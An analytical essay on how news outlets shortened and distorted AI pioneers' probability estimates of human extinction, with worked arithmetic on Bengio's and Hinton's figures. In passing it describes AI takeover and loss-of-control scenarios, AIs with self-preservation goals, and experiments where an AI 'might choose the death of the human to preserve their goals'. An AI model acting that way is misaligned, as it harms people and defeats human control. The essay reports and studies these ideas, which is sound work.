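# How the press reported AI pioneers' estimates of the probability of human extinction

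## What an expert's probability of extinction means, and what a news report can lose

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists whose work underlies most of today's artificial intelligence, and newspapers often call them the "godfathers of AI". Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could kill or overpower humanity, and each has at some point put a percentage on the danger. The best-known estimate is Hinton's "10 to 20 percent", which he gave on the BBC's Today programme in December 2024. Newspapers, broadcasters and websites have repeated these figures many times, usually in a much shortened form. Such numbers are harder to interpret than they look, and what a reader can learn from the short form depends on what they mean.

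### The three researchers

All three made their names with neural networks, programs that are built from many simple connected units and learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. This work was unfashionable for decades. Hinton started on it as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, three years after a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert persuaded much of the field that such networks were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy", Hinton recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*.

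Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates the error in a network's output and passes it backwards through the network, so that the machine can improve. LeCun, who had been a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's lab, developed convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detectors across a whole image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, patterns of activity that stand for words and let a network process and translate text. The field came round in 2012, when Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs, far ahead of anyone else. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave Hinton the Nobel Prize in Physics, jointly with John Hopfield of Princeton, for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. (Neither prize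 is for forecasting, though headlines about forecasts often mention both.)

Around the time of the Turing Award, LeCun thought the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, and Bengio said human-level AI might take a very long time. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital minds compare with human ones. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "I have suddenly switched my views."

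Bengio's change of mind took longer. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his website, he describes looking for ChatGPT's failures at first, then growing more worried through the winter and spring of 2023. His estimate of the time left until human-level AI fell from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. At the end of May, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete, he and Hinton were the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explained that the statement was only twenty-two words long because its signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

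In June 2023 LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", a phrase that Taylor (2023) put in the headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In October 2026, having left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, he still had "zero concerns" about extinction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Three people who won the same prize for closely related work therefore disagree about almost everything that a percentage would have to express.

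### A belief is not a frequency

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by collecting all the days on which the forecaster gave a 10 percent chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about one in ten of them. Statisticians call a forecaster who passes this test calibrated. A single rainy day doesn't show whether the 10 percent estimate was right. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against putting numbers on AI doom, gives the example of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on political and economic questions. They say 17 percent about hundreds of things, and roughly 17 percent of those things happen. Calibration is a property of the whole record, so a single estimate can't be calibrated on its own.

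There is no record of past human extinctions, so a 10 percent estimate of extinction is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly the speaker believes it will happen. Such a number can be interpreted as a willingness to bet. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, someone who thinks a team has a 20 percent chance of winning should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never played each other. A bet on a match can be settled, but nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would go extinct. Bengio concedes in his essay that people have no past experience with machines more intelligent than themselves, and so no statistics on what is safe.

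Cosmos Institute's conclusion from this, that a claim which cannot be wrong about the world tells you nothing about it, seems too strong. A subjective probability has to fit with the speaker's other beliefs and ought to change when evidence arrives, so a listener can at least ask what it rests on and what would change it. Numbers are also clearer than adjectives, which can hide disagreement. As the same explainer notes, "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1 percent to one person and below 20 percent to another. The essay is much more convincing about audiences. A viewer who hears on the news that a famous scientist sees a one-in-five chance of extinction will probably mistake the scientist's confidence for a measurement of the danger.

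A single figure also hides how sure the speaker is of the figure. Take two invented researchers who both say 15 percent. One has tried several ways of thinking about the problem and every one of them lands between 10 and 20. The other thinks that making advanced AI safe will turn out to be either easy or very hard, and doesn't know which: an 80 percent chance of a world where the risk is 2 percent, and a 20 percent chance of a world where it is 67 percent. The average is

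0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 67% = 15%.

A good experiment might hardly move the first researcher and might send the second to either extreme. In print they are identical.

A single figure can also misrepresent a group's estimates. When the research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years, the mean answer was 14.4 percent and the median 5 percent. At least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less, and a minority with high answers pulled the mean up. A headline could defensibly give either figure as the experts' estimate. Sometimes the people giving the estimates mislead readers themselves. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that writers who give only the lower bound of their estimate, because it is easier to defend and enough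 for their argument, leave readers anchored to the lowest number in the range.

### Extinction, takeover, catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being. Takeover means AI systems gain control that people cannot win back, whether or not anyone dies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and over a hundred other contributors, uses the milder phrase "loss of control". According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, this covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and experts differ widely on how likely these are. Catastrophe is a looser word for very large harm, which may or may not include extinction or takeover.

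*Disambiguating Doom*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, lists five things that people call doom and gives examples of each happening without the others. A nuclear war could kill billions, and the survivors could still recover completely. A permanent dystopia could destroy most of what the future might have held without causing extinction. Some of the confusion between these outcomes comes from academic work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* counted a threat as existential if it could either wipe humans out or ruin what intelligent life from Earth might otherwise become, which puts two very different outcomes under one name. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* blames this definition for the habit of treating extinction and loss of control as the same thing.

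Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, published separate estimates for AI takeover, mass death and a ruined future in April 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* later reproduced. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in those ten years. On these figures, most people survive in about half of the takeover cases. Christiano uses the terms slightly inconsistently, since one line of the breakdown uses "extinction" for the 9 percent that another line describes as the death of most humans.

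Six days later The Independent ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Christiano did not create ChatGPT, and his only estimate close to 50% was for humanity's future going irreversibly wrong in any way. A reader who took "doom" to mean death needed his 20% estimate that most humans would die.

"Doom" had been vague from the start. The earliest known use of p(doom), where p stands for probability, is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler, a sceptic, used it to mean the probability of the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it, and suspected that doom sells. The phrase survived as an in-joke among the site's readers and AI researchers, and reached the newspapers in 2023. By then some of its users were tired of it. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) points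 out that it can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or soon after someone builds either human-level AI or superintelligence, and that these could have very different probabilities. In a footnote, King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills us.

### Five questions

To understand such an estimate, a reader needs to know which event it covers, over what period, under what conditions (for example, that governments do not regulate AI), how the speaker arrived at it, and what range of values the speaker would accept.

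Each column below contains a claim that an expert could hold and that a hurried editor could turn into the invented headline "Expert says 15% chance AI ends humanity".

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Every human dies | AI takes control for good; most people live | A disaster kills billions, with AI among the causes |
| Time window | By 2100 | Within ten years of human-level AI | Ever |
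| Condition | None | No regulation | Someone builds superintelligence |
| Basis | A hunch, when the host pressed for a number | Three separate estimates multiplied together | The average of colleagues' opinions |
| Spread | Anything from 1 to 50 percent | 10 to 20 percent | Not stated |

The time window alone can greatly change what an estimate means. If the danger were the same every year, which is unrealistic, a 15 percent chance of extinction over a century would mean about a 5 percent chance over the next thirty years. A 15 percent chance over ten years would mean about an 80 percent chance over a century.

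Losing the condition attached to an estimate matters nearly as much. An expert might put the risk at 15 percent without regulation and 2 percent with it, and think regulation as likely as not, which makes the overall estimate 8.5 percent. A report that prints the 15 percent without its condition gives nearly double that estimate and leaves out the effect of regulation, which a voter or a minister could act on. A commenter on King's post complains that p(doom) in general, when stated without a condition, looks like a constant of nature, though it ought to depend on what people do.

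Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that before we give a one-off event a probability, we have to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction by AI could be treated as a case of a new technology going wrong or of a catastrophe befalling a species. The two descriptions lead to different numbers, and a reader can't tell from the number which one the expert based it on.

### From the interview to the list

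Most of the well-known estimates were first spoken aloud, when a host asked for a number and the guest gave one, often with a hedge before it and an explanation after it. Some of the five answers may already be missing because nobody asked for them. A reporter can't be blamed for leaving out a time window that the expert never gave, though the report could mention that there wasn't one.

The broadcaster or newspaper then writes up the interview and quotes the sentence with the number in it. The write-up is likely to leave out the basis and spread of the estimate, because experts tend to express them in hedges ("just a guess", "nobody really knows") that make a quotation longer and weaker. Other outlets rewrite the write-up, mostly without going back to the recording, and tend to drop the condition if it was in a neighbouring sentence. The headline has room for about a dozen words and rarely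 includes the time window. It usually mentions the event, but often in a stronger form, because "wipe out humanity" is shorter and more striking than "take control from people in a way they cannot reverse". Finally, somebody compiles a list of names and percentages, which may reduce the event to the word "doom". Anyone who later supplies the missing information has to contend with anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to stay near the first number they heard.

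Words can also change as they are reported, as Bengio's did. On 31 May 2023, a BBC headline said that he felt "lost" over his life's work. *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023), published by Fortune the same day, quoted him directly as saying "You could say I feel lost." *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported his "regret over his life's work" as fact. Bengio's essay says that he never told the BBC or anyone else that he felt lost over his life's work. He remembers telling the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing good.

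His denial is hard to reconcile with Fortune's quotation marks unless he used the word "lost" about something other than his life's work, and only the recording could show whether he did. The rewrites were not wholly unfair to him, since in the same essay he calls himself "wrong and short-sighted" for having ignored the harmful uses of his research. But regret is a firmer and simpler feeling than the one he describes, which came while he was still changing his mind.

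## Bengio's 20 percent in 2023, and his later warnings without a figure

On 14 July 2023 the Australian broadcaster ABC published *It started as a dark in-joke*, an article on how p(doom) had spread from AI circles into general conversation. Bengio told ABC he saw around a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". He based this on about a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, a better than 50 percent chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale, and about a 50 percent chance that people could hold off such attacks. He added that even a 0.1 percent chance of disaster would justify trying to prevent it.

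Readers rarely get this much explanation with a number. The pieces don't obviously multiply to 20 percent, though.

### Where the 20 percent comes from

For the catastrophe to happen, powerful AI has to arrive, somebody or something has to turn it on people, and the defences have to fail. The overall chance is the product of those three chances. If each is exactly one half, then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

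"Better than 50 percent" leaves some room in the middle. But even if an attack were certain, the total would only reach 25 percent, and a total of 20 percent needs the chance of an attack to be 80 percent:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%.

Most people who mean 80 percent don't say "more than 50". A reader who took "more than 50" to mean 60 percent would get a result of 15 percent, and might conclude that Bengio had rounded up generously or multiplied wrongly.

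He probably hadn't. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long post on his own website from the same year, set up the same calculation more carefully, as a poll for AI and policy experts. It asks for the probabilities of four statements:

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately give such a system a goal that would be catastrophic if the system achieved it.
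- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)).

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which is one minus the product of the chances that each doesn't happen. If B and C each have a 55 percent chance, the middle part is 1 − 0.45 × 0.45, or about 80 percent, and the total is about 20 percent. Even at 50 percent each, the total is 18.75 percent, which a person talking to a reporter would call "around 20".

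So "more than 50 percent" may well have been his figure for each of two dangers, malicious people and runaway machines, which ABC combined as "AI or humans". This is a reconstruction, because the post leaves the four values for readers to fill in.

One weakness of the formula is that it treats B and C as independent. If they always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 55 percent, the same as for each alone, and the total would fall to 13.75 percent. Some overlap seems likely, because if superhuman AI were cheap and badly guarded, both malicious and careless people could cause harm more easily.

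Another instruction in the post can raise the total. Bengio asks people who are unsure of the four probabilities to consider many possible sets of values, calculate the product for each set, and average the products. Suppose an expert thinks the three terms of the product are equally likely to be all 20 percent or all 80 percent. Each term averages 50 percent, and multiplying those averages gives 12.5 percent. But the two possible products are 0.8 percent and 51.2 percent, which average 26 percent. The inputs that ABC printed are therefore compatible with 20 percent, though they don't quite produce it.

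The 50 percent for human-level AI within a decade fits with his other writing. In the FAQ he gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. Ten years is the middle of that range if development is about as likely to take half as long as twice as long. His website essay gives the same range for human-level AI at 90 percent confidence, so he wasn't treating these percentages as exact.

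### What the 20 percent covered, and what later users kept

The meaning of Bengio's 20 percent depends mostly on which event it covers. He counts an outcome as catastrophic if a large fraction of humans die or if human rights and democracy are "severely hurt". Someone could give catastrophe in this sense a 20 percent probability and extinction a much lower one. He may have used a narrower meaning with ABC, but his other interviews that year suggest the broad one. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, which the journalist Garrison Lovely recorded in autumn 2023, he imagines a new species that can overpower people and says of the outcome, "I don't know if it means extinction." He tells Lovely that "loss of control" is a better term than existential risk, because people might lose control to an AI that doesn't destroy them.

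The ten-year window in statement A applies only to the arrival of the technology. The other three statements have no deadline, so the catastrophe itself could come in year eleven or year forty. All four statements also explicitly assume no structural and relevant regulatory change, which is a strong condition. Bengio estimated that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much, from 20 percent to a little over 0.02 percent. I doubt anyone should rely on the lower figure, but it shows how much of the 20 percent depended on governments doing nothing.

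Bengio based his estimate on his own judgement at each step, because nobody had data for any of them. He asked the experts for whole distributions, but the figure in the ABC article is a single number.

Other people who used the estimate left out much of this. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign to stop the building of superintelligence, includes Bengio's remark about things turning out catastrophic but not the steps behind it. Its introduction defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes", a narrower event than the one Bengio estimated. The footnote to his entry in Wikipedia's table, in the copy at PrivacyTools, gives the 50 percent for human-level AI and the more than 50 percent for its use against humanity, but leaves out the even chance of holding the attacks off. A reader who multiplies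 the two remaining figures gets at least 25 percent. Anyone who gives Bengio's p(doom) as 50 percent has mistaken one step of the calculation for the result.

Bengio soon seemed less comfortable giving an overall probability. In September 2023 he told Time that he couldn't bring the risks to zero, but that cutting the probability of bad things "by a factor of 10" would be worth doing, a goal that needs no starting figure. He told Lovely that "it's hard to be quantitative about these things". He explained that climate scientists can model the future climate, but he can't simulate human behaviour and research progress. He called it dishonest of critics to dismiss the danger as speculation, because people can only speculate about something that hasn't happened yet.

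### "Lost"

Bengio disowns the wording of the BBC's "lost" headline, which appeared six weeks before the ABC article. Other outlets quickly repeated the word. Reynolds's Press Association story was headlined *‘I feel lost’*. Pringle, writing for Fortune, quoted the longer "You could say I feel lost", followed by "But you have to keep going" and a call to engage and discuss. The shorter quotation kept the feeling but left out his point that people should carry on.

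City AM's *AI ‘godfather’ feels ‘lost’ over life's work* went a step further. Its headline said Bengio felt lost "after experts warn" of extinction, though he was one of the experts who had signed the warning. Pringle's story had a similar slip. It opened by describing all three godfathers as warning the industry to slow down, but later quoted LeCun asking why anyone would slow down the progress of knowledge.

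Bengio published his correction on 12 August 2023, more than ten weeks after the headline. His version of the BBC answer opens with the same words as Pringle's, then turns to the career he had built, where Pringle's has the "lost" sentence. Bengio and Pringle may each have cut a different part of one long answer. In the rest of the essay, Bengio mostly calls for humility on both sides. He writes that expressing certainty of doom is as incompatible with an open mind as ridiculing other people's views as science fiction.

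In April 2026, Robert Wiblin interviewed Bengio for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. Wiblin said that in 2019 Bengio had told The New York Times that worries about loss of control were "completely delusional and fantastical". Bengio replied, "I didn't say those words." Wiblin suggested "ridiculous" instead, and they agreed that Bengio had probably been talking about the Terminator films. Bengio didn't dispute the substance of the remark, and said that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off.

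### One interview, several headlines

Bengio spoke to the Wall Street Journal in the autumn of 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on the interview for Fortune on 1 October in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. The full headline ends with "within 10 years".

The story under the headline is milder. Bengio is quoted as warning of danger if people build machines that are "way smarter than us and have their own preservation goals". The ten years come from a paraphrase near the end, in which he predicts that "major risks" from AI models could start to appear in five to ten years and advises people to prepare in case they come sooner. That prediction is also conditional. It starts with "Otherwise", following a paragraph that calls for independent scrutiny of AI companies' safety methods.

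A danger that starts to appear within ten years is different from an extinction within ten years. A reservoir built above a town creates a flood risk as the water rises, but the dam may never fail. Fortune's headline applied the ten years to the disaster instead of the start of the risk. In Fortune's defence, "risks extinction within 10 years" could mean either, and Bengio may have been more specific in the part of the conversation that Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrased. He has also said that superhuman AI could be five years away, so he presumably wouldn't rule out a catastrophe within ten years. But the story's text doesn't include a prediction of one.

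Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction* used the same interview but dropped Bengio's uncertainty rather than the condition on time. According to the picture caption, he said that building machines smarter than us "will ultimately lead to the end of humanity". Further down, Futurism quotes in full his argument that even a 1 percent chance would be unacceptable, which he would not need if he thought the end was certain.

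The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards logged coverage of the interview as *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns of Existential Risk from Advanced AI* (2025). In the machine-written summary, Bengio warns that such systems "could pose an existential threat". The summary gives no ten-year deadline, so it is closer to his words than either headline.

On 12 May 2026 Fortune republished the story under the same headline. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had updated a few phrases, so that "in the past six months" became "in the past year" and the Journal interview was now dated to "October". A line at the foot noted the 2025 original. The ten-year period did not change, although it now seemed to start seven months later.

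In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that his latest research pointed to a technical solution for AI's biggest safety risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" (Fortune, 2026). The May version of the story doesn't mention this change in his outlook.

The Next Web published *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* the same week, with a headline that also ended "within a decade". It reported that Bengio had "renewed his warning" in a Wall Street Journal interview that Fortune had just republished, but Fortune had republished its own write-up of the interview, and the warning was seven months old. The Next Web's text still included the qualifications that the major risks "could materialise in five to ten years" and that even a small chance of catastrophe is unacceptable.

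Bengio had also told the Journal that in some experiments an AI with no other choice "might choose the death of the human to preserve their goals". The Next Web reported this as something the AI had done, writing that it "chose the latter". A reader in May 2026 could easily have thought that Bengio had just announced a deadline for extinction, when his most recent interviews had been about a way to avoid losing control.

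### One percent, "just to give a number"

Bengio does not seem to have replaced his 20 percent with a new estimate. He now cites 1 percent, as a threshold. He told the Journal that extinction, or the destruction of democracy, would be so bad that "even if there was only a 1% chance" it would not be acceptable. StationLM, a site with machine-made pages about podcasts, quotes him as saying in a December 2025 podcast, The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025), that a 1 percent probability would be "unbearable", and that he had picked the figure "just to give a number". He made the same point twice to Wiblin in April 2026.

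Anyone who mistakes this threshold for an estimate will think that Bengio's p(doom) has fallen from 20 percent to 1 percent. The 0.1 percent he mentioned to ABC in 2023 was also a threshold, and it appeared alongside his actual estimate of 20 percent. The five questions hardly apply to a threshold. It has no time window or basis, and the event varies. It is extinction or the end of democracy in the Journal, "something going really, really bad" in one answer to Wiblin, and everybody dying in another.

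Bengio gives fairly consistent reasons for warning of the danger without giving a figure. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he doesn't think anyone, himself included, can be sure that the companies' current approaches to safety will fail. He told Wiblin that "maybe it's all going to be fine" and that he hoped he was wrong. Since nobody knows whether the optimists or the pessimists are right, he thinks the rational response is to do at least enough to reduce the greatest risks. An exact probability adds little to that argument. A 1 percent chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1 percent chance amounts to 8 million.

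The argument shows that the problem deserves serious work, but it is less useful to a government deciding how much to spend or what to forbid, because that decision depends on how far a given measure would reduce the risk. Cutting the risk tenfold removes 18 percentage points if it starts at 20 percent, but only 0.9 if it starts at 1 percent. Bengio is harder to misquote now that he no longer gives an overall figure, but he has also given up the part of his 2023 estimate that a minister could have used.

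Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is working on what he calls Scientist AI, which learns to estimate which statements are true instead of imitating or pleasing people. He told Wiblin that about eight months of mathematical work had convinced him that such a system could come with guarantees against doing harm of its own accord. The guarantees wouldn't stop people from using it to do harm. He now thinks that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control.

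His 2023 formula gives a rough idea of how much this optimism could be worth. Suppose that Scientist AI worked so well that statement C, the runaway machine, dropped out altogether, and that everything else stayed at the values that produce 20 percent. The chance of malicious use would still be 55 percent, and the total would be

0.5 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 13.75%.

Completely solving the technical problem would remove less than a third of the risk. Even that overstates the benefit because, as Bengio told Wiblin, someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

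## Hinton on the BBC's Today programme, December 2024

Bengio gave a number early and later stopped giving one, whereas Hinton at first refused to give one. In an interview that CBS News published on 25 March 2023, the reporter Brook Silva-Braga asked him what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether they could put a number on it. Silva-Braga told him he could laugh the question off, and Hinton did, saying the chance was "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent". He added that it was "not inconceivable", and "That's all I'll say."

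"Not inconceivable" rules out only a probability of zero, so someone could say it whether they put the risk at 0.01 percent or 60 percent. Futurism's *It's not inconceivable* used the phrase as its headline and put "Nonzero Chance" underneath, which is about as much as anyone could infer from the phrase.

The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes Hinton's exchange because its author had seen several people share news articles about the remark, often without the context. Hinton went on to say that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe us out, and that he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". Shortly before, he had said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons "right away" if he had them. The post's author inferred that Hinton feared deliberate misuse more than an accident, and that he might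 have a substantial figure in mind that he didn't want on the record. Hinton more or less confirmed the second guess in 2024.

By May 2023 he had firmed up the adjective. He had "always kind of ignored" the threat of AI wiping out humanity, he said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, but "Now I think there's a significant chance of that." When the stakes are everybody's lives, 1 percent is significant, so this still wasn't an estimate. (The same article makes the logician George Boole his grandfather. Boole died in 1864 and was his great-great-grandfather.)

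In a December 2023 New York Times article about p(doom), the columnist Kevin Roose reported that Hinton saw a 10 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years if AI was not strongly regulated. That sentence gives the event, the time window and the condition, but not how Hinton arrived at 10 percent or how sure he was of it.

### Above 50 percent

Two different 50 percent estimates attributed to Hinton date from June 2024. On 14 June, BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported on a television interview in which he gave even odds that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years, which is a forecast about technology. "Outsmarts" in the headline suggests a contest that humanity loses, but Hinton was arguing that there was still time to prepare. He wanted governments to make companies spend 20 to 30 percent of their computing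 resources on studying how such an AI might escape human control.

The other 50 percent figure is about the danger itself. On 27 June METR, which tests what AI models can do, published a video of a question-and-answer session with Hinton. About 38 minutes in, he says he actually thinks the risk of "the existential threat" is more than 50 percent. He explains that he doesn't say so because other people think it is less, and that a plausible figure that takes in "the opinions of everybody I know" is "sort of 10 to 20 percent". He adds that we have a good chance of surviving but had better think very hard about how.

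Hinton's range was therefore what he was prepared to say after allowing for colleagues who disagreed with him, not simply what he believed when he considered the arguments himself. Some forecasters distinguish between an independent impression, which is the probability a person would give on their own reading of the evidence, and an all-things-considered view, which also counts other people's judgements as evidence. A person can reasonably hold both at once, but they answer different questions.

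In the Spectator interview Hinton used "the existential threat" to mean AI wiping out humanity, and in the METR session he talked about surviving it, so he most naturally meant extinction. He named no time window, and the figure makes little sense with a short one. If AI has only an even chance of overtaking us in 20 years, the chance of its destroying us in that time can't be much above 50 percent, even if overtaking us is always fatal. If the chance of smarter-than-human AI within 30 years is 60 percent, a total risk above 50 percent would still require AI to destroy us in more than five out of six of the cases where it arrives, which seems at odds with his view that we have a good chance. He was probably assuming that superhuman AI arrives, or setting no deadline, or both.

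If Anyone Builds It, the campaign against superintelligence, quotes Hinton's sentence with "more than 50 percent" on its page of experts' comments and accurately introduces it as one of his "personal estimates". The page omits what he said immediately afterward, when he allowed for his colleagues' views and gave his public figure of 10 to 20 percent. Whoever compiled the page had watched more than the one sentence, since a note there corrects Hinton's earlier claim in the video that Eliezer Yudkowsky is 99.999 percent confident of disaster. (Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book the campaign is named after.) Newspapers in December 2024 had reported only the 10 to 20 percent.

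### A toy average

Hinton didn't show any arithmetic, and he may not have done any. But it is easy to see how a belief above 50 percent could turn into "10 to 20" with an invented example. Say his own view is exactly 50 percent, his colleagues' average is 1 percent, and he ends up at 15 percent, the middle of his range. If he took a weighted average, with weight *w* on his own view, then

*w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 1% = 15%,

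which gives *w* = 14/49, or about 0.29. That is two votes out of seven. He has given his own opinion twice, five colleagues have said 1 percent each, and (2 × 50 + 5 × 1) / 7 = 15. To arrive at 10 percent he would have to give himself a weight of about 0.18, and to arrive at 20 percent about 0.39. On this picture the range from 10 to 20 reflects how much he trusts himself against his colleagues, and has little to do with how uncertain he is about AI.

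The weight depends on the method of averaging, though. Many forecasters prefer to average odds, because on a scale of odds going from 1 percent to 2 percent is about as big a step as going from 33 to 50. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, a 1 percent chance is 1 to 99, and 15 percent is 15 to 85. Using the weighted geometric mean,

1^*w* × (1/99)^(1 − *w*) = 15/85,

and *w* comes out at about 0.62. The same three percentages now have Hinton trusting himself more than all his colleagues together. So nobody can work back from "10 to 20 percent" to how deferential he was being, even knowing his private number and theirs.

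It is debatable whether Hinton should defer to his colleagues at all. They have read the same papers, and many have worked on neural networks for decades, so if most of them see much less danger, that is some evidence that he is mistaken. But the result of deferring depends on whom he counts. "Everybody I know" includes LeCun, whose estimate is close to zero, and may include people near Yudkowsky's end of the scale. Someone with the same private belief but different friends could end up at 3 percent or at 60.

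A newspaper reader might reasonably average Hinton's 15 percent with LeCun's roughly zero to get 7.5 percent, but this would count LeCun's opinion twice, because Hinton had already taken it into account in his 15 percent. Averaging LeCun's figure with Hinton's private one, taken as 50 percent, would give 25 percent.

A blended estimate can also change when other people revise their views. In the toy example, if the five colleagues go from 1 percent to 8 percent, the average becomes (2 × 50 + 5 × 8) / 7 = 20 percent. Hinton could then announce a higher figure without having changed his own mind.

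### "Not really"

Guest editors take over some editions of *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, between Christmas and New Year. The BBC (2024) announced in November that Sir Sajid Javid, a former Conservative chancellor, would edit the 27 December edition and use it to explore the benefits and risks of AI.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV gave a full account of Hinton's remarks. An interviewer asked whether his views on a potential AI apocalypse had changed. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied. When Javid suggested the odds were going up, he said, "If anything", and explained that people have never dealt with anything cleverer than themselves. He asked how many examples there were of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and gave only one, a baby controlling its mother, which he said had taken evolution a lot of work. He thought people would be like three-year-olds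 next to advanced AI.

Hinton's "Not really" is clear, but his "If anything" is less so, because the phrase usually comes with a direction ("if anything, it's gone up") and he left Javid to supply it. The natural reading of the two replies together is that he hadn't changed his mind much, and that if he had, he was a little more worried.

His "Not really" was also accurate in a way that listeners probably couldn't have known, because he had given METR the same range in June. The estimate he gave on 27 December was at least six months old, and the main change since June was that he had won a Nobel Prize.

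### How it became a rise

Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024), updated on 30 December, focused entirely on the increase. It opened by reporting that Hinton had "shortened the odds" of AI destroying humanity, then said he had "upped" his earlier estimate of 10 percent to as much as 20. The American site Common Dreams put regulation in its headline, *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, but its first sentence said Hinton believed the chances "are growing". In Greece, Proto Thema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* reported that the chances of extinction had increased.

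NDTV described Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate as "an increase from his earlier prediction of a 10% likelihood", then quoted him in the next paragraph answering "Not really", so a careful reader could notice the tension. Macao News readers couldn't, because its quotation leaves out both "Not really" and "If anything" and begins at "We've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves".

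| Report | What the 10 to 20 percent is a chance of | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV | Human extinction | An increase, followed by "Not really" |
| Macao News | "Wiping out humanity", and elsewhere "catastrophe" | "Upped" |
| Common Dreams | Human extinction | Chances "are growing" |
| Proto Thema | "Catastrophic consequences" | Chances of extinction have increased |
| DY365 | Human extinction | None in the headline |

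The regional Indian channel DY365 came closest to what he said. Its *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns of 10–20% Risk of Human Extinction* (2024) has a headline that ends with "in Next 30 Years", which gives the range, the event and the time frame without reporting an increase.

The inference in the other headlines, that Hinton had raised his estimate, is defensible. His last widely published figure was 10 percent, and the new range had an upper end of 20 percent and a midpoint of 15. When Javid gave him the chance to say that his estimate hadn't changed, Hinton didn't take it. A reporter working from the radio on the last Friday of December would have had no particular reason to know about a remark 38 minutes into a specialist video.

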